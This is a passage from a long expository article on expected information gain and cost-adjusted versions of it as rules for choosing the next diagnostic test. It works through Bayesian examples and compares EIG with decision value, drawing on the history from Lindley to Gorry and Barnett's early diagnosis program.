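# Expected information gain as a rule for choosing the next diagnostic test, and the version divided by cost

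## The problem of choosing the next test, with a worked example

Expected information gain (EIG) scores a medical test, or any other experiment, before anyone runs it. It measures how much the result will change current beliefs on average. A doctor choosing among several tests can compute the EIG of each and order the one that scores highest. A second version of the rule divides each score by the test's cost. Lindley (1956) proposed the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than at a decision. In *TestBED*, a software toolkit for designing experiments, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the most common objective in their field.

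A patient's complaint often fits several diseases, and the tests that could tell them apart differ in accuracy, price, discomfort and delay. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, describes a 42-year-old non-smoker who has had a dry cough for six months. A chest X-ray, routine blood tests, a diary of breathing measurements and trials of two treatments barely narrow the possible diagnoses. Then the doctor asks when the cough varies. The patient mentions exercise and cold air, and one breathing test confirms asthma. Willis wrote the case for teaching, but it shows that a rule for choosing tests has to identify the informative question before the answer is known.

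### Beliefs before and after a result

In this example, a patient has a 0.20 probability of having a disease before any test. This probability, called the prior, can come from the share of similar patients who turn out to have the disease or from the doctor's judgement. The doctor can choose between two invented tests. Blood test A costs 20 dollars and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80, meaning it flags 80 percent of people with the disease and clears 80 percent of people without it. Biopsy B, in which a surgeon removes a tissue sample, costs 400 dollars and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95.

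Now picture 1,000 such patients, of whom 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. Test A flags 160 of the ill and, wrongly, 160 of the healthy. Half of the 320 people with a positive result are therefore ill, so a positive A raises the probability of disease from 0.20 to 0.50. The other 680 people test negative, and 40 of them are ill, which gives 0.059. These revised probabilities are the posteriors. Bayes' rule does the same arithmetic for any prior p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

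posterior after a positive result = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

posterior after a negative result = (1 − Se) × p / ((1 − Se) × p + Sp × (1 − p))

For the biopsy the formulas give 0.826 after a positive result, which 23 percent of patients will get, and 0.013 after a negative one.

The average of the posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the result that leads to it, equals the prior. For test A, 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.20. Allenbrand (2026) derives this property from the laws of probability in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests. It holds for any test whose results a doctor interprets using Bayes' rule, and beliefs that satisfy it are coherent. A doctor who expects a test to raise the probability of disease on average already has reason to raise it before testing.

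Sensitivity matters most for ruling a disease out, and specificity for ruling it in. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025) compares two tests at a prior of 0.50. One has sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.80, and the other has sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98. On the sensitive test, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.024, which nearly rules the disease out, while a positive result raises it only to 0.831. On the specific test, a positive result raises the probability to 0.976, while a negative result lowers it only to 0.169.

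### Entropy and KL divergence

To compare tests on one scale, a doctor needs a number for how uncertain a set of probabilities is and another for how much a result has changed it. Both start from surprise. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise: one bit for a coin that lands heads, 6.6 bits for a finding with a probability of one in a hundred. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possibilities. If p(d) is the probability of diagnosis d, and the sum runs over all diagnoses,

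H = Σ p(d) × log₂(1 / p(d))

Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, uses the example of a patient with four possible diagnoses, whose probabilities are 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right diagnosis by asking about the most likely one first. For a single disease that is either present or absent, entropy ranges from zero, at a probability of 0 or 1, to one bit, at 0.50. At the prior of 0.20, it is 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.722 bits.

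Entropy alone misses some of what a test can do. One of the results in Benish's example changes the four probabilities to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The second diagnosis was the favourite and now the third is, yet the entropy is still 1.75 bits, because the same four numbers have only changed places. The doctor has plainly learned something. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) registers the change. Write p(d|r) for the probability of diagnosis d once result r is known. Then

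KL(r) = Σ p(d|r) × log₂( p(d|r) / p(d) )

Each term compares the new probability of a diagnosis with the old one and is weighted by the new one. For the reshuffled diagnoses the sum is 0.625 bits. For a positive result on test A it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8), or 0.661 − 0.339 = 0.322 bits. If the probability went from 0.50 to 0.20 instead, the sum would be 0.278 bits, so the measure is not a distance in the strict sense.

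KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. Applying this to each ratio p(d)/p(d|r) shows that the negative of the KL divergence is at most a positive constant times (Σ p(d) − Σ p(d|r)), where both sums run over the diagnoses still possible after the result. The second sum is 1 and the first is at most 1, so this bound is zero or less. The divergence is zero only when the result leaves every probability unchanged.

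### EIG, and why three formulas give one number

Before the test the doctor does not know which result will arrive. EIG is the KL divergence averaged over the possible results, each weighted by its probability p(r):

EIG = Σ p(r) × KL(r)

Other authors define the same quantity as the expected fall in entropy, or as the mutual information between disease and result. To see that these agree, split the logarithm inside KL(r) into two parts. One part, summed over the diagnoses, is minus the entropy of the posterior, so

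KL(r) = Σ p(d|r) × log₂(1 / p(d)) − H(after r)

Average both sides over the results. The last term becomes the expected entropy after the test. In the other term, the factor log₂(1/p(d)) does not depend on the result, so the averaging falls entirely on p(d|r). For coherent beliefs the average of p(d|r) is p(d), and the term turns into Σ p(d) × log₂(1/p(d)), the entropy before the test. What remains is

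EIG = H(before) − average H(after)

The third form needs only a substitution. The product p(r) × p(d|r) is the probability p(d,r) that diagnosis and result occur together, so the definition of EIG becomes

EIG = Σ p(d,r) × log₂( p(d,r) / (p(d) × p(r)) )

This is the usual definition of mutual information. It is symmetric in disease and result, so EIG is also the entropy of the result minus the entropy the result would still have if the doctor knew the true diagnosis. Test A comes up positive with probability 0.32, which has an entropy of 0.904 bits. For a patient of known status, the result still has an 80-20 split, with an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the EIG is 0.182 bits. For the biopsy, the same subtraction is 0.778 − 0.286 = 0.492 bits. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) set out all these forms for experiments in general in *Optimal experimental design*, and add that the score is zero only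 when the result is independent of what the experimenter wants to know.

The full example, result by result:

| Result | Chance of the result | Posterior | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 0.32 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.278 | 0.322 |
| A negative | 0.68 | 0.059 | 0.323 | 0.399 | 0.117 |
| B positive | 0.23 | 0.826 | 0.667 | 0.055 | 1.308 |
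| B negative | 0.77 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.248 |

The last two columns differ in every row, but both average 0.182 bits for A and 0.492 bits for B when each row is weighted by the probability of its result.

In the first row, a positive A leaves the doctor less certain than before, since a disease that was probably absent is now as likely as not. Benish gives a more extreme case, a screening result that moves a probability from 0.005 to 0.5. Entropy rises from 0.045 bits to 1 bit, while the KL divergence is 2.826 bits. Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, notes that, for data of any kind, a single observation can carry negative information if information means a reduction in entropy, but the average over all observations cannot be negative. This is because, as derived above, the expected fall in entropy equals an average of KL divergences, none of which is negative.

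Clinical writing does not always distinguish between the two measures. Willis defines the information gain from a single finding as the drop in entropy, and illustrates it with four equally likely diagnoses whose probabilities become 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 after a finding. The gain is 0.64 bits by either measure, but only because the diagnoses were equally likely at the start. With an uneven prior the two measures differ, as in the table.

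Neither measure is ideal for tracking the information gained about one patient over several tests. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (2006), a paper on how nerve cells encode what an animal perceives, explains that KL divergence is the only way to divide mutual information among single outcomes that never gives a negative share, but that the divergences from successive steps don't add up. In an example from Benish, a screening test raises a person's probability of cancer from 0.05 to 0.30, and a more definitive test then lowers it to 0.01. The two steps have divergences of 0.467 and 0.446 bits, but the divergence straight from 0.05 to 0.01 is only 0.036 bits. Reductions in entropy do add up from step to step, but some of them are negative. These problems don't affect the choice of test, which depends only on averages, because both measures have the same average.

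Expected KL divergence and the expected fall in entropy agree when beliefs are coherent. Suppose a doctor overreacts to a positive result on test A and moves to 0.70 instead of 0.50, with everything else unchanged. The posteriors now average 0.264 instead of the prior of 0.20. The expected KL divergence is then 0.348 bits and the expected fall in entropy is 0.220 bits, both above the true 0.182.

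Coherence is also a weaker condition than accuracy. Probabilities can average back to the prior and still be too extreme in both directions, in which case the formulas give the same gain, but it is too high. This matters whenever a model supplies the posteriors. *Beyond Binary Cutoffs* (2026) follows emergency patients with suspected kidney stones through five stages, from history to blood tests, and trains a separate machine-learning model at each stage on the facts available by then. The gain from a stage is the drop in the average entropy of the predicted probabilities, measured from a baseline of 0.610 bits, the entropy when 85 percent of patients have stones, as they did here. This drop reflects real information only to the extent that the predictions match how often patients with those predictions have a stone.

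### What moves the score

A test's EIG depends on the prior. With the same sensitivity and specificity, test A would score 0.278 bits at a prior of 0.50 but only 0.012 at a prior of 0.01. The prior can also change which of two tests scores higher. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, imagine a doctor with two blood tests for one condition. The first misses almost no one who has the condition but wrongly flags half of the healthy. The second is wrong 18.4 percent of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. At a prior of 0.50 both tests score about 0.31 bits. Above 0.50 the first test scores higher, and below it the second does. Go and Isaac argue that a cautious doctor who does not trust the prior could reasonably choose the second test, because its score holds up better if the prior is somewhat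 wrong.

*Entropy removal of clinical features* (Samadian, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of the starting entropy removed by each of 405 symptoms, signs and tests from 23 published reviews. Nearly half remove less than 20 percent, compared with 25 percent for test A and 68 percent for the biopsy. More accurate findings usually removed more entropy, but one finding for heart attack had high sensitivity and specificity and still removed only 27 percent, which Samadian and colleagues attribute to how rare the disease was among the patients. The paper's printed formula for false negatives uses specificity where sensitivity belongs, so if the calculations followed it, the percentages for studies without raw counts are wrong.

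The definition also allows tests with more than two possible results, and reducing these to positive or negative loses information. Benish describes a 1981 analysis of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken during exertion. One segment of the tracing sinks when the coronary arteries are narrowed. Over most of the range of priors, recording only whether the segment sinks by more or less than one millimetre loses about a third of the information in a six-way reading.

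The score does not measure importance. Benish points out that learning a patient has died, when the chance of survival was even, gives exactly as much information as learning that a fair coin landed heads. Similarly, the sensitive test and the specific test from *From blue November to broader diagnosis* both score 0.545 bits at a prior of 0.50, although the first is better for excluding a disease and the second for confirming it.

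### Two rules and two answers

The first rule is to order the test with the highest EIG, which here is the biopsy, at 0.492 bits against 0.182 for blood test A. The second is to order the test with the highest EIG divided by cost. Blood test A yields 0.182 / 20 = 0.0091 bits per dollar and the biopsy 0.492 / 400 = 0.0012, so A ranks first by a factor of more than seven. The biopsy would have to cost less than about 54 dollars to rank first. Allenbrand's cost term includes the wait for a result and other burdens on the patient as well as money, and Willis warns that an informative test may still be unsuitable if it is invasive or expensive.

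Both rules are greedy because they select the test with the best score now without accounting for what the doctor could do afterwards. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call such choices myopic, because each choice also affects how much later steps can reveal. The alternative is to compare policies, which are complete plans that specify, for every possible series of results, which test to do next or whether to stop.

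Neither rule scores the policy of giving everyone the blood test (A) and a biopsy (B) only to those who test positive. If the two tests err independently, both among the ill and among the healthy, the probability of disease after a positive A is 0.50, and the biopsy then has an EIG of 0.714 bits. After a negative A, its EIG is 0.192 bits. The policy's expected gain is therefore 0.182 + 0.32 × 0.714 = 0.411 bits, and its average cost is 20 + 0.32 × 400 = 148 dollars. A biopsy for everyone has an expected gain of 0.492 bits and costs 400 dollars per person. Giving everyone both tests, in either order, has an expected gain of 0.541 bits and costs 420 dollars per person.

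That last figure is less than 0.182 + 0.492 because the two tests provide some of the same information. Benish finds this overlap in a study of 1,057 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. A risk score from the history and examination gave 0.111 bits, a blood test for a protein called D-dimer gave 0.125, and the two together gave 0.197. Two tests can also give more information together than the sum of their separate scores. For an invented pair of tests whose results are correlated differently in the ill and the healthy, Benish gets 0.281 bits from one, 0.083 from the other and 0.424 from both, which is 0.060 bits more than the sum.

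## Two ways to value a test, 1956 to 1979

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure the information in a message, and in 1956 Lindley adapted it to measure the information in an experiment. Lindley's experimenter has no decision to make based on the result, and so no gains or losses to count. The natural thing to measure is therefore the change in the experimenter's own probabilities. There was also a mathematical reason to use entropy. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022), a review of the theory's use in medical testing, mentions a proof by Khinchin that entropy is the only measure that satisfies a few reasonable postulates.

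Doctors usually have a decision to make when they choose a test. By the early 1960s, statisticians had an alternative to expected information gain called decision value, which counts only how much a test improves what the doctor does next. The measures can rank two tests in opposite orders.

### Information over a series of tests

EIG adds up over successive tests in the following sense:

EIG(both tests) = EIG(first) + average EIG(second, given the first result)

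This follows because each gain is a fall in entropy. The average entropy after the first test ends one fall and starts the next, so it cancels when the gains are added. The second term uses the beliefs that hold after the first result, which is why the separate scores of blood test A and the biopsy did not sum to their joint score. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, explains that a plain sum would be too strong a requirement, because almost no measure in use meets it and a perfect experiment performed twice yields no more than the same experiment performed once.

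Each repeat of a test adds less information, on average, than the run before it. Suppose a test R has sensitivity 1.00 and specificity 0.60, and a patient's prior probability of disease is 0.20. A positive result raises that probability to 0.385 and a negative result lowers it to zero, and the EIG is 0.222 bits. If each run errs independently of the others, a second run adds 0.183 bits on average and a third adds 0.133. EIG equals the entropy of the result minus the entropy it would have if the doctor knew the patient's status. The second entropy, averaged over patients, is the same for every run, but the first shrinks on average because earlier results help predict the next one. An individual result can still make a repeat more informative. After a positive first run, a second run has an EIG of 0.353 bits, more than the first run had. In practice, a repeat may make the same mistake for the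 same reason, and then it adds less than these figures.

Lindley also suggested a rule for a series of experiments. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (Loxley and Cheung, 2021) describes it as follows. The experimenter performs the experiment with the largest expected gain and continues until the results have provided a preassigned amount of information. A doctor could apply this by testing until entropy falls to, say, 0.30 bits, which happens once the probability of disease is below about 0.053 or above about 0.947. Both limits require the same certainty, whatever the disease or treatment. But for a mild illness with a dangerous treatment, a doctor would want much more certainty before treating than before sending the patient home.

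### Value as a better decision

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) starts from the decision to be made. Raiffa and Schlaifer taught at Harvard Business School and wrote for problems such as how much stock to order. They complained that statisticians paid lip service to consequences while treating the numbers .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. Their analysis needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world (in medicine, the diagnoses), a probability for each state, and a utility U(a,d) that measures how good action a is when the state is d.

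The calculation runs backwards. For each result the test could give, the doctor works out the posterior and finds the action with the highest expected utility. Averaging these best utilities over the possible results gives the expected utility with the test. Subtracting the expected utility of the best action without the test leaves the decision value:

decision value = Σ p(r) × max over a [ Σ p(d|r) × U(a,d) ] − max over a [ Σ p(d) × U(a,d) ]

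Raiffa and Schlaifer then subtract the cost of the experiment and call what remains the net gain of sampling. This requires value and cost to be in the same unit. Money is the obvious choice, but they note that the number of patients cured could serve equally well. Bits can't be converted to dollars, so the cost-normalised version of EIG divides by cost instead of subtracting it.

Ronald Howard concluded in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that a theory must consider the consequences of outcomes, as well as their probabilities, to describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

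### A test that informs and a test that helps

Suppose that treating an ill person brings a gain of 4,000, that treating a healthy person does harm worth 6,000, and that leaving a person untreated counts as zero. At a probability of disease p, treatment is worth 4,000 × p − 6,000 × (1 − p) on average. This is zero when

p = 6,000 / (4,000 + 6,000) = 0.60

which is the treatment threshold. Above it the doctor should treat, and below it the doctor should not.

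The prior is 0.20, and the doctor can order either test R or a second test, S, at the same cost. S has a sensitivity of only 0.40 but a specificity of 0.99. Among 1,000 such patients, S flags 80 of the 200 who are ill and 8 of the 800 who are healthy.

| | Test R | Test S |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a positive result | 0.52 | 0.088 |
| Posterior after a positive result | 0.385 | 0.909 |
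| Posterior after a negative result | 0 | 0.132 |
| EIG (bits) | 0.222 | 0.171 |
| Decision value | 0 | 272 |

Under the EIG rule, the doctor should order R. But no result of R can raise the probability of disease above 0.60, so the doctor would leave the patient untreated with or without the test. A positive result on S leads to treatment. For every 1,000 patients tested with S, 80 gain 4,000 each and 8 lose 6,000 each, a net gain of 272,000, or 272 per patient.

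Allenbrand proves that a test has positive decision value only if at least one of its results would change the action. If the same action is best before the test and after every result, its expected utility averaged over the results equals its expected utility before the test, because the posteriors average to the prior. Any cost or burden then makes the test a net loss. The proof assumes that the doctor's list of actions is complete. A negative R excludes the disease with certainty. If that would let the doctor stop an expensive work-up or reassure a frightened patient, the utilities should include that benefit, and R would have some value.

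The ranking also depends on the patient's prior probability of disease. At a prior of 0.70, the doctor would treat if no test were done. R is worth 1,080 because its negative results spare 60 percent of healthy patients a harmful treatment, while S is worth only 102. EIG also ranks R first at this prior.

A single result can lower expected utility, just as it can raise entropy. *Changes in Utility as Information* defines the information in an observed result as the change in expected utility, and notes that this may well be negative. At the prior of 0.70, treatment has an expected utility of 1,000. A negative S lowers the probability of disease to 0.586, just under the threshold, so the doctor no longer treats and expected utility falls to zero. The result was still useful, since treating at 0.586 would have lost 142 on average. The change in utility and the loss avoided differ for each result,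 but both average 102 over the possible results. Likewise, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence can differ for a single result but have the same average.

### Choosing a measure of uncertainty

EIG and decision value are two cases of one formula. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) let the experimenter choose any non-negative function that assigns an amount of uncertainty to a set of probabilities. The information in an experiment is then the uncertainty of the prior minus the expected uncertainty of the posterior. If the function is entropy, this difference is EIG. The function must be concave to guarantee that no experiment has negative information. Concave means that the uncertainty of an average of beliefs is never less than the average of their uncertainties. This works because, for coherent beliefs, the prior is an average of the posteriors.

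DeGroot thought that the choice of function should depend on how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the possible actions and their losses are known, the losses determine the function. In the treatment example, uncertainty is the loss the doctor expects from not knowing the patient's status. Below the threshold, this is 4,000 × p, the gain missed by leaving ill people untreated. Above it, the loss is 6,000 × (1 − p), the harm from treating healthy people. At the prior of 0.20, the expected loss is 800, which is the most any test could be worth. A test's decision value is the fall in this expected loss.

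Test selectors have used at least two other functions. The Gini index is 1 − Σ p(d)², the probability that two patients drawn at random from the same group have different diagnoses. Misclassification error is one minus the probability of the most likely diagnosis, or the chance that the best guess is wrong. For the patient with a prior of 0.20, all four functions can be compared directly:

| Measure of uncertainty | Before testing | Average after R | Average after S | Fall with R | Fall with S |
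|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.222 | 0.171 |
| Gini index | 0.320 | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Misclassification error | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Expected loss from not knowing | 800 | 800 | 528 | 0 | 272 |

R comes out ahead only under entropy. The curvature of entropy is proportional to 1 / (p × (1 − p)), so it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, whereas the curvature of the Gini index is constant. Moving a patient from 0.20 to zero, as a negative R does, therefore counts for much more in entropy than in the Gini index.

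Misclassification error is the decision value for a doctor who considers a needless treatment as bad as a missed one, which puts the threshold at 0.50. It gives zero to every test that cannot change the most likely diagnosis. Blood test A from the previous section and test R both score zero at this prior, so the measure provides no basis for choosing between them. Danielle Sent and Linda van der Gaag compared the three measures in *On the Behaviour of Information Measures for Test Selection* (2007), using a probability model built for cancer patients. They found that entropy and the Gini index are close over a wide range of probabilities but differ towards the extremes, which can lead to different series of tests. They judged misclassification error less suitable because it tends to leave the choice of test arbitrary.

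### When every measure must agree

For some pairs of tests the choice of measure makes no difference. One test is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second test's error rates using only the first test's result and a random device such as a die. David Blackwell found this condition in 1951 and 1953, and Ginebra builds a general definition of information on it.

The biopsy and blood test A from the previous section are such a pair. Someone with a biopsy result could roll a die and reverse the result on a six. The biopsy is right 95 percent of the time, so the altered result would be right with probability 5/6 × 0.95 + 1/6 × 0.05 = 0.80, among the ill and the healthy alike. Test A has the same error rates. Anyone with the biopsy could therefore make decisions as if they had test A, so the biopsy cannot do worse in any decision.

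Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if one test does at least as well as another in every decision problem, it can imitate the other. Ginebra accordingly requires a measure of information to be a real number, to be zero for an experiment whose results do not depend on the truth, and never to rank an experiment below one that it can imitate. EIG and every version of DeGroot's measure with a concave function meet these conditions, so they all rank the biopsy at least as high as A.

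When two tests each have two results, one is better if its two posteriors enclose both posteriors of the other. The biopsy's posteriors are 0.013 and 0.826, which enclose A's, 0.059 and 0.50. R's are 0 and 0.385 and S's are 0.132 and 0.909, so the ranges overlap but neither contains the other. R cannot replace S, because any rule based on R that flags 40 percent of the ill also flags at least 16 percent of the healthy, while S flags only 1 percent of the healthy. S cannot replace R either, because it misses 60 percent of the ill, and a rule based on S can catch them all only by flagging every patient.

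For pairs like R and S, the theorem guarantees that R is better for some decisions and S for others, as the treatment example confirms. If the harm of treating a healthy person is reduced from 6,000 to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.20, and R is worth 480 and S only 312. The EIG of both tests is unchanged because it does not depend on the harm. Ginebra also stresses that the ordering ignores what experiments cost. A biopsy that is better than a blood test for every decision may still not be worth twenty times the price.

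### Bits as a substitute for utilities

In 1971, I. J. Good and W. I. Card recommended using information measures for diagnosis, which Casagrande and colleagues believe was the first application of information theory to medical diagnosis. They held that a doctor should maximise expected utility, including both the patient's health and the various costs. But because utilities are hard to estimate and searching a large tree of possible tests is laborious, they proposed substitutes, which they called quasi-utilities. One was the KL divergence from the initial probabilities of the diseases to the later ones, and another was mutual information. They treated patient and doctor as the two ends of a communication channel, and showed that expected divergence and mutual information select the same test. A third was the expected weight of evidence. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood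 ratio, which is the probability of a finding if one diagnosis is true divided by its probability if another is.

In 1973, according to Casagrande and colleagues, Metz, Goodenough and Rossmann applied a similar method to radiology, using mutual information to compare imaging systems. An image reader can be more or less strict about what counts as abnormal, and each level of strictness has its own sensitivity and specificity. Metz and his co-authors calculated the information at each level, which shows the most information each system can provide. Asch and co-workers objected in 1990 that mutual information does not correctly measure what a test reveals about a patient's prognosis.

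The argument from unknown utilities is weaker when a doctor needs to know them only roughly, as in the choice between R and S. If the gain from treating an ill person is 4,000, S has the higher decision value whenever the harm of treating a healthy person is above about 1,540, and R does whenever it is below. A doctor who is sure only that the harm is between 2,000 and 10,000 can therefore choose S. Allenbrand recommends this kind of analysis, in which the doctor varies the harms and costs over plausible ranges and looks for the point where the preferred action changes. The quasi-utility is most useful when those ranges are too wide to settle the choice, or when there are too many diagnoses and treatments for anyone to write the utilities down.

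### Bernardo's proof

José Bernardo, a former student of Lindley's, gave EIG a stronger defence in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). He agreed that the standard way to design an experiment is to maximise expected utility, and that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. He then treated the scientist's report as the decision. The scientist must announce a probability for each possible truth, and receives a score once the truth is known.

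The score has to satisfy two conditions. It must be strictly proper, which means that the only way to get the best expected score is to report one's real beliefs. It must also be local, which means that the score depends only on the probability given to the truth, and not on how the scientist divided the rest among the wrong answers. Bernardo showed that a smooth score with both properties must have the form

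score = A × log q(d) + B(d)

where q(d) is the probability that the report gave to the true diagnosis d, A is a positive constant, and B(d) may depend on the diagnosis but not on the report.

The proof is short when the number of diagnoses is finite. Let u(d, q(d)) be the score. A doctor with beliefs p chooses the report q that maximises Σ p(d) × u(d, q(d)), subject to the reported probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, p(d) × u′(d, q(d)) has the same value for every diagnosis, where u′ is the rate at which the score rises with the reported probability. For honest reporting to be the best choice, the maximum must be at q = p, so p(d) × u′(d, p(d)) is the same for every diagnosis. If the probability of the first diagnosis stays fixed while probability moves from the second to the third, the expression for the first does not change, so the others, which equal it, do not change either.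 The shared value is therefore a constant, A, whatever the probabilities are. Then u′ = A / p, so the score is a logarithm.

Under this score, with A = 1 and B = 0, the expected score of an honest report is minus the entropy of the doctor's beliefs. For the patient with the prior of 0.20, the expected score is −0.722 before any test and averages −0.500 after test R. The improvement of 0.222 is R's decision value in the reporting problem and also its EIG. The two are equal for any test, so a doctor who orders tests by EIG chooses the same tests as one whose task is to report honest probabilities under a logarithmic score.

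Locality is the more debatable condition. A modern exposition, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, describes locality as harder to motivate than honesty. Under locality, a doctor who gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.60 gets the same score whether they gave the other 0.40 to a harmless condition or to one that calls for dangerous surgery.

The logarithmic score is one of many that reward honest reporting. Such scores are called proper, and according to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), every decision problem generates one. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes another, the Brier score, which is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the truth, with the truth written as 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the rest. The expected Brier penalty of an honest report is the Gini index.

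Locality excludes the Brier score only when there are at least three possible diagnoses, a condition that *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) attaches to Bernardo's result. The proof above needs this condition because it moves probability between two diagnoses while holding a third fixed. When the patient either has one disease or does not, the probability given to the truth fixes the probability given to the alternative, so every score is local, including the Brier score. In that case Bernardo's conditions do not decide between R and S. A doctor who reports honestly should order R under the logarithmic score and S under the Brier score.

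## The first programs that chose tests, 1967 to 1993

Good and Card proposed information as a substitute for utility partly because searching a tree of possible tests takes so much work. By then, G. Anthony Gorry had written a program that searched the first branches of such a tree. He wrote it at MIT for his doctorate, using patient data that G. Octo Barnett of Massachusetts General Hospital obtained for him, and the two presented it to doctors in 1968. It ranked tests by decision value. Twenty years later, a program that looked for faults in electronic circuits ranked its measurements by entropy. In practice both programs looked only one test ahead, which does little harm in circuits but can do considerable harm in medicine.

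### Gorry and Barnett's program

*Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) divides the program into three main parts: the information structure, the inference function and the test-selection function.

The information structure held the medical knowledge. It listed each disease's prior probability, the probability of each finding in a patient with that disease, the cost of every test and, for every pair of diseases, the cost of diagnosing one when the patient has the other. Gorry (1967) explains in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that the code itself contained none of this, so a user could load different contents and apply the same program to another branch of medicine or to broken machines.

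The inference function applied Bayes' rule to each new finding. The usual shortcut treats findings as independent among patients with the same disease, but Gorry let the user declare exceptions. For example, if two signs could not occur together, the program gave the second a probability of zero once the doctor had seen the first. Findings unrelated to the disease were harder to handle. A patient with a severe cough may also have a sore ankle. If the program gave a sore ankle zero probability in tuberculosis because it is not a sign of the disease, that finding would permanently rule out tuberculosis. The program therefore sorted findings into groups that a single disease could explain and kept separate probabilities for each group. It worked first on the group with the gravest expected diagnosis, so it could follow up one sign of cancer before several signs of a cold.

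The test-selection function compared the loss from deciding now with the loss from testing first. Write l(i,j) for the cost of diagnosing disease i when the patient has disease j. Then

loss of deciding now = min over i [ Σ l(i,j) × p(j) ]

loss of testing first = cost of test + Σ p(r) × min over i [ Σ l(i,j) × p(j|r) ]

The program recommended the test with the smallest loss, and made a diagnosis once no test was expected to reduce the loss by more than its cost. This rule uses Raiffa and Schlaifer's net gain, expressed as losses. Borst (1999), in a commentary also titled *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, gives example losses of 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the opposite mistake. Gorry and Barnett conceded that such losses are very hard to determine, and thirty years later Borst considered the question of how to weigh them still largely open.

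### Results on tumours and heart defects

Gorry tested the program on two sets of real patients and reported each case in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967). The first set was 12 people with bone tumours. A radiologist, G. S. Lodwick, had compiled the probabilities of 53 findings in nine types of tumour, and 32 tests could reveal those findings. Gorry gave the program about nine findings at the start and let it choose the tests after that. In every case it reached the same diagnosis as it did when given all the findings, and ten of the 12 diagnoses matched the pathologist's. By Gorry's count it used an average of 16.7 tests per patient instead of 30, although his figures for the individual cases average about 15.5.

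Gorry thought this saving was unimportant. Almost all the findings come from reading a single X-ray image, so once the doctor has it, another finding costs practically nothing.

Each test cost 1 and each wrong diagnosis cost 100,000, so the program should have accepted any test that cut the chance of error by more than one in 100,000. Yet in one case it stopped with the leading diagnosis at a probability of 0.80, when the complete findings would have raised it to 0.99. Because all mistakes carried equal losses, a test could reduce expected loss only if its result could change the most likely diagnosis, and no single remaining test could do that. On average, the leading diagnosis had a probability of 0.80 when the program stopped, compared with 0.85 when it had all the findings.

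In ten simulated tumour cases, the program used 17 tests on average and diagnosed nine cases correctly. Gorry generated the cases from the same probabilities that the program used to diagnose them, which made them easier than real ones.

The second set was nine patients with suspected congenital heart disease. Homer Warner had compiled probabilities for 57 findings in 35 conditions, including a normal heart. The program started with the results of seven physical-examination tests and chose 5.8 more on average, compared with 33 tests for a complete work-up. Its most probable diagnosis was right in only three of the nine cases, the same three as when it had every finding. In one patient it chose a single test and gave the wrong defect a probability of 0.96, which rose to 1.00 with the complete findings. The errors therefore came mainly from the table of probabilities or the way the program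 combined them, and choosing tests well could reduce the number of tests but not correct those errors.

In one heart case, the choice of tests did matter. The patient had a transposition, in which the two great arteries are switched. Its probability was 0.20 given the complete findings, but below 0.01 given the results of the tests the program chose.

Borst found that, in the results Gorry and Barnett published in 1968, the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.26 for conditions with ten or fewer patients in the study and 0.69 for conditions with more than ten. Borst suggests that the medical knowledge may be better for common diseases, but adds that the difference could be due to chance.

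### Working backwards from the last decision

Gorry knew how to find the best plan exactly. The method is to draw the whole tree of tests and results, start at the end, where only a treatment decision remains, and work back to the beginning. For example, suppose the available tests are blood test A, which costs 20 dollars, and biopsy B, which costs 400 dollars, and their errors are independent. The prior is again 0.20, and the gain of 4,000 and harm of 6,000 put the treatment threshold at 0.60.

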